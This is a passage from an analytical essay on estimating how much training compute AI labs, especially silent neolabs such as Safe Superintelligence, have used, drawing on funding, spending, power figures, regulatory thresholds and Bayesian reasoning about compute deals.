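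By contrast, a small budget tends to raise the run share. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to R&D, a run that uses 8% of the R&D compute would cost $2 billion. A neolab with $1 billion a year couldn't pay for such a run even with no other expenses. To train a model close to that size, it would have to accept a much higher run share than OpenAI's, as Arcee and Hugging Face did at their own scale, and cut back its experiments.

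For the lab with $1 billion of compute a year, the choice of share gives very different runs, again at $2 per H100e-hour, 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation:

| Run share | Basis | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | GPT-4.5's share of OpenAI's R&D compute, by cost | 6e25 FLOP |
| 27% | 100 days on every chip | 2e26 FLOP |
| 63% | SmolLM3 | 4.5e26 FLOP |

The last row would require a run of about 230 days on all the lab's chips, leaving only 135 days for experiments. That is possible but unlikely for a lab whose purpose is research. A share between 8% and 27% is more plausible if the lab has decided to train a large model.

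A private lab may not have decided to put much of its compute into one large run. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai sell access to their models, so they have to keep training new ones that customers will pay for. A lab with patient investors and no customers doesn't have to. If it divided the year's compute equally among a thousand experiments, its largest run would use about half as much compute as Trinity Large.

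The share of a neolab's compute that goes into its largest run can also change suddenly. The lab might do only small experiments for two years and then spend much of its remaining money on a single run. Until that run began, the share would be close to zero, and an estimate based on the shares measured at product companies would overstate the compute used to train its largest model many times over. After the run, an estimate based on those shares could be too low.

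## How wide the estimates are

Run share is the least certain factor in the conversion, but every other factor adds error too. An outsider can report the combined result as a ceiling or as a 90% interval, which is a range the outsider believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Usually the remaining 10% is split evenly between values above the range and values below it. The ceiling can be more than ten times the top of the interval, so it matters which one is reported.

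### Combining the errors

Suppose a neolab has raised about $1 billion and disclosed nothing else. For each factor, the table gives a central guess and an error factor. An error factor of 2 means the estimator is 90% confident that the true value is between half and twice the guess.

| Factor | Central guess | Error factor | 90% range | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | $1 billion | 1.3 | $0.77–1.3 billion | 3% |
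| Fraction spent so far | 40% | 2 | 20–80% | 23% |
| Share of spending on compute | 60% | 1.5 | 40–90% | 8% |
| Price per H100e-hour | $2 | 1.4 | $1.43–2.80 | 5% |
| Utilisation | 40% | 1.3 | 31–52% | 3% |
| Run share | 20% | 3 | 7–60% | 57% |

These guesses are illustrative, and the range for run share leaves out the lowest shares in the previous section, such as DeepSeek's. With 16-bit training, the central guesses give an estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP for the largest run.

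Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, and when errors are independent, their squares add. So the combined error factor comes from squaring the natural logarithm of each error factor, adding the squares, taking the square root and converting back:

- 0.07 + 0.48 + 0.16 + 0.11 + 0.07 + 1.21 = 2.10
- √2.10 = 1.45
- e^1.45 = about 4.3

The 90% interval therefore runs from 8e24 to 1.5e26 FLOP, an 18-fold span. Run share alone accounts for over half the variance. The table leaves out numerical precision. If 8-bit and 16-bit training seemed equally likely, including it would increase the error factor to about 4.7 and raise the central estimate by 40%.

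This rule assumes that each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which can't be exactly right for a fraction, since fractions stop at 100%. Epoch AI handles such cases with simulations. It draws a random value for every factor, computes the result, repeats this many times and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles. It acknowledges that some of the ranges it draws from involve guesswork.

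Simulation and hand calculation agree closely on simple problems. For Anthropic's estimated 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, Epoch AI's simulation gives a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Combining Epoch's ranges for the spending rate ($2.73–4.47 billion a year) and the price ($1.51–2.52 an hour) by hand, by adding squared logarithms, gives 146,000 to 298,000.

### How far the ceiling is from the interval

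To calculate a ceiling for the same lab, an outsider would assume that it raised $1.3 billion, spent everything on chips at $1.43 an hour, reached 52% utilisation and used all the compute for one training run. That gives 1.7e27 FLOP in 16-bit, or 3.4e27 in 8-bit. Even the 16-bit figure is about 50 times the central estimate and 12 times the top of the interval.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The ceiling of 1.7e27 FLOP can rule out a claim that the lab trained a model with 1e28 FLOP. It isn't evidence that the lab came close to the ceiling, because that would require every factor to be at its extreme at once.

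The interval assumes that the lab puts a sizeable share of its compute into one run. If the lab is doing only small experiments, its largest run could be thousands of times smaller than the bottom of the interval. Widening the run share's error factor doesn't represent this uncertainty well, because the outsider doesn't know which of two quite different kinds of lab this is.

The same guesses give a passable estimate for Inflection, whose ceiling was 270 times too high. Applied to its $1.525 billion in funding at the 2023 price of $3 an hour, they give 3.5e25 FLOP, with an interval that barely includes the 1e25 FLOP the company reported. An outsider who knew that Inflection trained mostly in 8-bit would have doubled the estimate, and the interval would no longer have included the reported figure.

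### When errors go together

The factor of 4.3 is much smaller than 21, the product of the six error factors, because independent errors partly cancel. Errors with a common cause cancel less. For example, a lab preparing a very large run is likely to spend its money faster, spend more of it on chips and put more of its compute into that run. An outsider who doesn't know about the plan will underestimate all three.

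If each pair of those three errors has a correlation of 0.5, the combined error factor rises from 4.3 to 6.7 and the span widens from 18-fold to 44-fold. If all six errors always went in the same direction, the error factor would be the full 21 and the span about 450-fold.

Other correlations narrow the interval. For example, cheap chips may be harder to use efficiently, so a lab that pays less than expected may also get lower utilisation. A correlation of 0.5 between those two offsetting errors would lower the factor only slightly, to 4.1.

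Epoch's models include a few correlations between errors. Epoch assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in Anthropic's reported spending for 2024 and for 2025, two figures that come from the same news outlet. Elsewhere it treats errors as independent, which it calls a simplification.

### Two estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI's computing capacity is a useful test because Epoch AI has estimated it in two ways. The power model takes the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed (0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025) and converts it to computing capacity using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. The spending model uses reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025 to estimate the rate of spending at each year-end, then divides that rate by a rental price.

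| Date | Power model, H100e (90% interval) | Spending model, H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The 2025 estimates are 6% apart. For 2024, the spending model's central estimate is 32% higher, just outside the power model's interval. Epoch prefers the power model because OpenAI stated its capacity at each year-end, whereas the spending model estimates a year-end rate from annual totals.

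Two models can give similar estimates and still share an error. Both probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. According to Epoch AI's documentation, these could add up to about 25% to the total, though Epoch had earlier given 50% as an upper bound. OpenAI can't reassign these chips to research, so whether to count them depends on what the estimate is for.

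The comparison suggests that OpenAI's gigawatts more likely cover only the computing equipment than the whole site. Epoch gives a 10% chance that they cover the whole site, but that would put the 2025 figure at just over 1 million H100e, below the spending model's entire interval.

### Anthropic's spending and its power

Anthropic's computing capacity looks closer to OpenAI's when estimated from power than from spending. In a leaked memo, OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 75% of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was 42% of OpenAI's.

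Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year, its Amazon and Google chips may be cheaper, its chips may do less computing per watt, or the two figures may use different accounting. Epoch bases its estimate on the memo but allows for a true power of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. This gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Two Amazon data centres that Epoch tracks probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting its Nvidia and Google chips.

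Anthropic's prospectus allows a test of the first explanation. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives compute and infrastructure costs of $7.33 billion for 2025. Tom's Hardware gives $2.33 billion for the first half, which leaves $5 billion for the second. Anthropic's spending therefore grew late in the year, but so did OpenAI's. Anthropic spent at an average annual rate of $10 billion in the second half of 2025 and about $13.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the rate at the turn of the year was perhaps $12 billion. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, its annual rate had reached about $24 billion by then. Anthropic would have been spending about half as much as OpenAI, which closes only a small part of the gap between 42% and 75%.

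Cheaper chips could explain much of the rest. At $12 billion a year, 1.19 million H100e cost about $1.15 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.60 for OpenAI by the same calculation. Epoch thinks about half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so a price that low is plausible. An outsider still can't tell whether the price was that low or the memo overstated a competitor's capacity.

### What a silent lab leaves out

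The best-documented labs have the narrowest intervals. The table shows Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025. The OpenAI estimate uses the power model. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

| Lab | H100e | 90% interval | Error factor | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 1.2 | The company's chip counts |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.3 | The company's power capacity |
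| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.4 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.6 | Google's chips and a rough estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1.64 million | 1.6 | Meta's chips and a rough estimate of the lab's share |

These error factors are too small for a lab like SSI, because Epoch starts from a figure for spending, power or chips, and a silent lab has published none. For Anthropic's reported 2024 and 2025 spending, Epoch allows an error of about 20%. In the worked example, uncertainty about funding, the fraction spent and the share spent on compute gives an error factor of 2.3 for compute spending. Adding uncertainty about price raises it to 2.5 for the chip-hours the lab bought, compared with about 1.45 for OpenAI's capacity in the spending model. None of Epoch's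 intervals for capacity includes the uncertainty about run share.

The range for the fraction spent could easily be too narrow as well. According to the prospectus quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Revenue had paid some of its bills, but even its total compute spending since the start of 2023, about $19 billion, was less than 15% of what it had raised, well below the 20–80% range in the example. Any lab that has recently closed a large round could be in the same position.

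### Checks against later filings

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, is the best test so far of outsiders' spending figures. It gives spending of $7.33 billion for 2025. The press had reported $6.8 billion, which is 7% lower and well within Epoch's allowance for error. Reuters describes the $7.33 billion as a threefold rise from 2024, which implies about $2.4 billion for that year, close to the $2.5 billion in press reports.

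Epoch's estimate of the spending rate at the end of 2024 is also close. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $11.6 billion, or $2.08 for each dollar of compute, so its compute cost about $5.6 billion. That was 300% more than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). The second quarter of 2025 therefore cost about $1.4 billion, which leaves $930 million for the first quarter, or $3.7 billion a year. Epoch had estimated $3.6 billion a year for the end of December 2024. Because spending was rising quickly, the true rate in December was probably somewhat lower than in the first quarter, but within Epoch's interval.

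Readers can't confirm Epoch's chip counts from the prospectus, however. Tom's Hardware found no gigawatt figures in it and no breakdown by chip type. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't say how it divides that compute among training, research and serving customers. An outsider therefore can't calculate the size of Anthropic's largest training run from the prospectus.

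OpenAI filed for its own listing confidentially and has pushed it to 2027, so the only comparable evidence is its leaked audited accounts for 2025, which journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's costs were $34 billion and that close to half went to Microsoft. That is only loosely consistent with $16.3 billion of cloud spending, because Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's revenue and OpenAI rented chips from other companies.

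SpaceX's filings give more detail about hardware. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated xAI's capacity at the end of 2025 as 600,000 to 700,000 H100e. In September it published two figures, 615,000 in its announcement and 635,000 in the documentation. The chips in SpaceX's prospectus account for about 554,000 H100e of that capacity. The estimates are stable, but this wasn't a blind test because they already relied on company statements about the Colossus data centres.

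In its filings, SpaceX reported one gigawatt of capacity for 31 March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of December, so Epoch estimates a one-in-three chance that part of a second group of 110,000 Blackwell chips was already running by then. The whole group would have added 278,000 H100e.

Outsiders' totals for Anthropic's future contracts varied much more. Reuters reported $518 billion from an earlier draft of the prospectus, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a slightly higher figure. Tom's Hardware reached $782–807 billion. Anthropic then filled in the total it had left blank, which was $895.4 billion according to *Anthropic's S-1* (National Law Review, 2026). Tom's Hardware came closest partly by luck, because its sum appears to include about $150 billion of deals without a fixed price, which Anthropic's total excludes.

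By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, but only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The smaller figure is a better starting point than the total for estimating what Anthropic could train in 2027.

### The accuracy regulators expect

Developers have to estimate their own compute far more accurately than outsiders do. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines in July explaining how to make these estimates under the EU's AI Act. A developer can estimate compute from its hardware or count operations directly.

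Either way, the estimate must be within a 30% margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* and Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers must also keep records of their method. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold.

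The guidelines include two sample calculations from published chip-hours, and both assume 50% utilisation. If a run achieved only 35%, the estimate would be 43% too high, and that error alone would use up the whole margin. A developer can avoid this by measuring its own utilisation, which an outsider can't do.

The example's interval, 8e24 to 1.5e26 FLOP, also includes the 1e25 threshold. Under the example's assumptions, there is about a 92% chance that the lab has trained a model above it, so an outsider could reasonably suspect that the Act's stricter duties apply but couldn't confirm it.

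### Which disclosures would help most

The table shows how much each disclosure would narrow the estimate in the worked example if the disclosed figure were exact and the other errors stayed the same.

| What the lab discloses | Remaining error factor | Span of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used in its largest run, and for how long | 1.3 | 1.7-fold |
| Run share | 2.6 | 7-fold |
| Chips in use over the year | 3.1 | 10-fold |
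| Yearly spending on compute | 3.2 | 11-fold |
| Fraction of its capital spent | 3.6 | 13-fold |
| Share of spending that goes on compute | 4.0 | 16-fold |
| Price per chip-hour | 4.1 | 17-fold |
| Exact funding, or utilisation | 4.2 | 17-fold |
| Nothing | 4.3 | 18-fold |

The factor of 1.3 in the first row may be too low. Arcee's run seems to have achieved only about 9% utilisation, and Epoch allows a factor of three when utilisation is the main unknown. If a lab published its model's parameter count and number of training tokens, that would remove the uncertainty about utilisation too.

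If a lab published exactly what it spends on compute, the estimate of its largest run would still be uncertain by a factor of 3.2. If it also published its run share, the factor would fall to 1.5. The press reports funding rounds and yearly spending far more often than run shares, and even Anthropic's 335-page prospectus doesn't include one.

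## Telling small experiments from frontier-scale training

In the worked example, a lab with $1 billion had a largest run between 8e24 and 1.5e26 FLOP. Whether such a run is frontier-scale depends on the definition. Legislators use fixed FLOP thresholds, while analysts check whether a run's compute is close to that of the largest known runs at the time. Many other people just mean that the model is among the most capable. A model can meet some of these definitions without meeting all of them.

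### Fixed legal lines

The European Union's threshold for stricter rules is 1e25 FLOP of training compute. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still listed this figure in July 2026, although the Commission has to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, and the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold that does match them.

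California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 1e26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. Besides pretraining, California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

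Outsiders can learn little from either law about a lab that discloses nothing voluntarily. California requires a public report only when a developer deploys a frontier model, and only developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue have to publish a safety framework. The EU's duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, so a lab that keeps its model to itself probably has nothing to report. The absence of any filing is therefore weak evidence that a lab is small. California's law may become more useful, because from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, partly by considering whether people outside the company can verify them.

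### A share of the largest run

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model as near the frontier if it used more than 10% of the compute of the largest run. The largest is Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, so the threshold is now about 5e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's model database uses a looser test, under which a model qualifies if it ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. In Epoch AI's table of notable models, which ends in September 2025, the tenth-largest is Grok-2 at 3e25 FLOP.

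The next table applies the tests to some of the models in that list.

| Model and release | FLOP | Above 1e25 (EU) | Above 1e26 (California) | Share of largest known run at release | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1e25 | yes | no | 100% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8e25 | yes | no | 76% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.4e24 | no | no | 7% | 0.7% |
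| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 2.1e26 | yes | yes | 60% | 42% |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0e26 | yes | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | 1.5e25 | yes | no | 3% | 3% |

GPT-4 was the largest known training run when OpenAI released it. A lab that repeated it today would use 4% of Grok 4's training compute but would still exceed the EU's compute threshold. More models exceed a fixed threshold every year. The first model Epoch identified above 1e26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

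Even for famous models, compute estimates can be too rough to show whether a model is above or below a threshold. In an earlier list, Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP to train, which is below California's threshold. The later estimate of 2.1e26 is above it and fits the hardware better, since the 185 million chip-hours estimated for GPT-4.5 would give about 2.6e26 FLOP in 16-bit at 40% utilisation.

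There is no good estimate for any frontier model of 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then over a year old, as the largest known run, and nothing in its *Data Insights* from mid-September to 18 November estimates the training compute of a newer model. Epoch finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six), and sixteen months of that growth from Grok 4 would give about 4e27 FLOP. However, Epoch warns that it has little data on closed models after early 2025, and a developer's next model can use less compute than its last, as GPT-5 did.

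Informal estimates are lower. A forum discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, puts Anthropic's Mythos and another 2026 model, Spud, at about 1e27. It assumes 200,000 H100s training in 8-bit for three months at 40% utilisation, which comes to 1.3e27. Another discussion, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also gives 1.3e27 for what is probably Mythos 5. The first estimate describes what a company with that much power could have trained, and nobody has confirmed that the run happened. I use 1e27 below as a tentative reference point for 2026. If it is right, the 10% line has already moved from 5e25 to 1e26.

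### Capability

A model's capability doesn't closely follow its training compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute because OpenAI had found better post-training methods, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

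A lab can also get a capable model by fine-tuning someone else's, without a large training run of its own. In the EU, the lab takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, the threshold would be about 1.7e26 FLOP.

None of this can be applied to a lab with no public model. Epoch's benchmark method is off by only a factor of 2.2 on average, but it needs a model to test. Epoch also finds large models by checking new releases, leaderboards and download counts, none of which would include such a lab. Only the two compute definitions can still be used, and for most neolabs the evidence on compute is mainly financial.

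### What money can rule out

The table gives the cost of one run at each reference point. The cheapest terms are $0.70 per H100e-hour, 8-bit training and 50% utilisation, as in the earlier lower bound on Grok 4's cost. The middle terms are $2 per H100e-hour, 16-bit training and 40% utilisation.

| Reference point | FLOP | Cheapest terms | Middle terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU line | 1e25 | $2 million | $14 million |
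| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | $4 million | $29 million |
| 10% of Grok 4 | 5e25 | $10 million | $70 million |
| California line | 1e26 | $20 million | $140 million |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | $98 million | $700 million |
| Tentative 2026 frontier | 1e27 | $196 million | $1.4 billion |

A lab with less money than the figure in the third column almost certainly hasn't done the run. A lab with more could have afforded it, but we can't tell from this whether it did the run, since it may not have spent the money on training.

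Nearly every neolab in the news has more than $2 million, so funding can't rule out that they train above the EU's threshold. It rules out more labs if frontier scale is defined as the scale of Grok 4.

The next table gives the ceiling assuming the cheapest terms, and a realistic range, for three sizes of lab. The range comes from scaling the previous section's worked example up or down, keeping its central guesses and its error factor of 4.3. The last four columns give the chance that the largest run passed each threshold.

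| Capital | Ceiling, FLOP | Realistic range, FLOP | Over 1e25 | Over 5e25 | Over 1e26 | Over 5e26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2.5e26 | 4e23 to 7e24 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% | impossible |
| $1 billion | 5e27 | 8e24 to 1.5e26 | 92% | 33% | 11% | under 1% |
| $10 billion | 5e28 | 8e25 to 1.5e27 | over 99% | 98% | 92% | 33% |

Like the interval they come from, these percentages apply only to a lab that is trying to train a large model.

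The lab with $50 million can't have matched Grok 4, even with every factor in its favour. It could have passed the EU's threshold by spending nearly all its money on one model. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 1e26 model, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025), and Epoch puts that model at 3.3e25. But Anthropic had far more than $50 million and didn't have to pay for experiments and salaries out of the same sum. Arcee is a better comparison because it had raised about as much as this lab. Its Trinity Large model used 1.3e24 FLOP, close to the 1.7e24 in the middle of this lab's estimated range.

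The definitions conflict most for the $1 billion lab. If it is training a large model, that model very likely exceeds the EU's threshold but probably not California's.

A lab with $10 billion could afford at most 100 times Grok 4's compute, so its funding doesn't rule out any training scale of interest. A serious attempt at a large model would probably pass both legal thresholds but would have only about an 11% chance of reaching 1e27 FLOP.

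### What a compute deal is evidence for

An outsider who can't rule frontier-scale training out may look for signs of it, and the most visible sign is a large compute agreement. To judge how much it tells us, compare two hypotheses. On the first, the lab is putting much of its compute into one large model. On the second, it is running many small experiments. The rule for updating between them is:

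**odds after the news = odds before × probability of the news if one large run ÷ probability of the news if many small experiments**

As an illustration, suppose we start with a 20% chance that a well-funded neolab is training one large model. That may be too high, because Epoch counts a historical median of only three models a year that used more than 10% of the largest run's compute, usually from the big developers.

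The lab then announces a large compute deal. A lab training a large model would almost certainly need one (perhaps 90%), and a lab running small experiments would probably want one too (perhaps 70%). The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which raises the probability that the lab is training a large model from 20% to 24%.

The ratio is this low because experiments use so much compute. OpenAI's largest run in 2024 took around 10% of its research compute, so even at a company that trains frontier models, most research compute went to other work. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that the big companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. Investors that sell cloud services may also require a lab to buy computing from them, regardless of how the lab uses it. When prices are rising, as they were for most of 2026, a lab has good reason to lock in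 chips before it knows exactly how it will use them.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption that 70% of labs running small experiments would sign such a deal. If 90% would, the deal is no evidence either way. If 40% would, the chance of a large run rises to 36%. The deal alone would make a large run more likely than not only if fewer than 23% would sign one, which is hard to believe.

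The size of a compute deal relative to the lab's staff matters more than its total value. A 50-person lab that spends $2 billion a year on compute spends $40 million per person, about eight times what Anthropic spends per person on research computing. Its researchers would struggle to use that much on small experiments. Coding agents are making this easier, though, and may soon let a few people run far more experiments at once. Epoch finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on these agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month.

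### Facts that would change the odds

The table does the same calculation for other things an outsider might learn, always starting from 20%. The probabilities are again illustrative.

| News | If one large run | If many small experiments | Ratio | Chance of a large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large compute deal | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 24% |
| A tenfold expansion from an unknown base | 50% | 35% | 1.4 | 26% |
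| Chips leased for a year or more | 90% | 85% | 1.1 | 21% |
| Tens of thousands of chips leased for only three to six months | 20% | 5% | 4 | 50% |
| One connected cluster of at least 50,000 H100e | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Reliable news that the lab has no such cluster | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 6% |

A single cluster is evidence of a large training run because the chips in such a run have to exchange results constantly over fast links, while small experiments can run on separate groups of chips in different buildings. Fifty thousand H100e could deliver 1.7e26 FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, enough to pass California's threshold. The ratio isn't higher because cloud providers build large connected clusters anyway, and a lab can rent one and divide it among its researchers for small experiments.

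The cluster also has to be big enough for the run. According to Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the chip before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. You thinks a 1e27 run needs at least 200,000 GPUs. A lab with a 50,000-chip cluster could therefore train at well above GPT-4's scale but still be far below the 2026 frontier.

A long chip reservation is weak evidence of one long training run, because most providers want commitments of a year or more from every customer. A short lease on a very large number of chips is stronger evidence, because a steady programme of experiments would be cheaper on a long lease, while a lab that needs a huge cluster for one run might pay extra to have it for four months.

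The size of the training run that a tenfold expansion such as SSI's would allow depends on how much compute the lab had before. Expanding from 500 to 5,000 H100e would allow a 100-day run of 1.7e25 FLOP, which is less than GPT-4 used, while expanding from 15,000 to 150,000 would allow a 100-day run the size of Grok 4's.

We can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If we learned of both a connected cluster and a short lease, each with a ratio of 4, multiplying the ratios would raise our estimate from 20% to 80%. But a lab that rents a huge cluster for four months has usually chosen the size and the lease length together, and one announcement may report both. The right estimate is therefore between 50%, which either fact alone would give, and 80%.

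### Could better algorithms make up the difference?

One objection is that compute is the wrong thing to measure. If algorithms improve quickly, a small run today could match a much larger run from a few years ago, and a lab with a low FLOP estimate might still be at the frontier.

Better algorithms have made training more efficient over time, although estimates of the speed vary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Its small-scale experiments and survey of other work account for a gain of less than 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training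 run, and including it brings the paper's total to about 6,900 times, or 2.2 times a year.

Individual models can do better. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model of that name performs about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro while using 8 or 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. If both had trained on the same amount of data, the Flash model would have used about a third to a sixth of the training compute. The comparison comes from DeepSeek's own tests, and the company credits part of the gain to better data. Compute efficiency varies by a similar amount among models of about the same date. When Epoch tested its benchmark method on DeepSeek-V2, the scores implied 4.6 times as much compute as the model had used.

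More efficient algorithms don't change the ceilings or the legal thresholds, which are all measured in FLOP. They do matter for the third definition, though they help a small lab match older models much more than they help it catch up with competitors. By late 2026, matching GPT-4 would take about 7e23 FLOP if efficiency had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year, or 5e24 FLOP if it had improved by a factor of 1.5. The central estimate for the $50 million lab, 1.7e24 FLOP, falls between the two.

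Matching the current frontier is far harder because the large developers have better algorithms too. The $1 billion lab's central estimate is 3.4e25, about 29 times less than 1e27. Closing that gap with algorithms alone would require a lead of nearly four years if algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5 times a year, or more than eight years if it improves 1.5 times a year. If the largest gains only appear in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, the lab would need an even bigger lead. Some neolabs exist because their founders believe such a jump is possible. Funding figures can't rule that out, but it would be a surprising discovery, and I wouldn't assume one when estimating what a lab has trained.

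### Could a partner supply the compute?

A second objection is more damaging because it applies to the ceiling itself. A partner could give a lab access to chips without any payment or investment visible to outsiders. The lab with $50 million can't afford Grok 4's run even on the cheapest terms, but it is only $48 million short, and a friendly cloud provider could cover the difference.

On the middle terms, the gap is $650 million, 13 times what the lab has raised. A company that gives away that much computing normally wants shares in return, so the deal would show up as investment, which the ceiling already includes. In 2026, the company would also have been turning away paying customers.

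A hidden frontier-scale run is still physically possible. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take 146,000 H100e, under 1% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about five million. A lab backed by a company of that size could do a frontier-scale run on 3% of its partner's chips, and the run wouldn't show up in the partner's accounts.

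The claim that a lab has too little money for a frontier-scale run assumes that nobody gave it compute beyond what the money we counted could buy. This is a safe assumption for an independent lab that rents at market prices. If the lab's main investor runs a cloud, an outsider should calculate a second ceiling on the lab's compute from the chips that the investor could plausibly spare.

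## Safe Superintelligence as a worked case

Two of SSI's investors, Nvidia and Google's parent company Alphabet, design AI chips, so a ceiling based on its capital has the weakness just described. But SSI has also said how much it expects its computing capacity to grow, which labs that disclose little rarely do. Combining that statement with press reports of what Nvidia paid for its stake gives a second estimate of SSI's capacity, several times lower than what its early funding could have bought.

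Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv and no revenue. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and still follows human intentions. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that the company published no research in its first two years. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sutskever told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's.

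### What SSI, its suppliers and the press have disclosed

The evidence on SSI's resources comes partly from the companies and partly from the press:

- SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch in 2024, according to Singh, who cites The Economist.
- It raised about $2 billion more in 2025, according to the report that JNS relays.
- In April 2025 it entered a partnership with Google for access to TPUs, with no stated size. TPUs remained its main chips until the Nvidia deal, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.
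- In November 2025 Sutskever said that SSI had raised $3 billion in total.
- On 27 July 2026 SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership. Their joint statement, published by NVIDIA (2026), says that a "substantial investment", combined with access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, will let SSI increase its compute "by an order of magnitude". SSI's own post on X, which Dina quotes, promises "10x our compute in the next 12 months".
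- The press puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion. Neither company gave a sum when they announced it.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, while Singh puts it at $8 billion. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* lists rounds of $1 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion, totalling $8 billion. Globes doesn't itemise its total, but leaving out the $1 billion first round would produce it. Sutskever's $3 billion figure includes that round, so $8 billion is the better total, although $5 billion of it rests on press reports.

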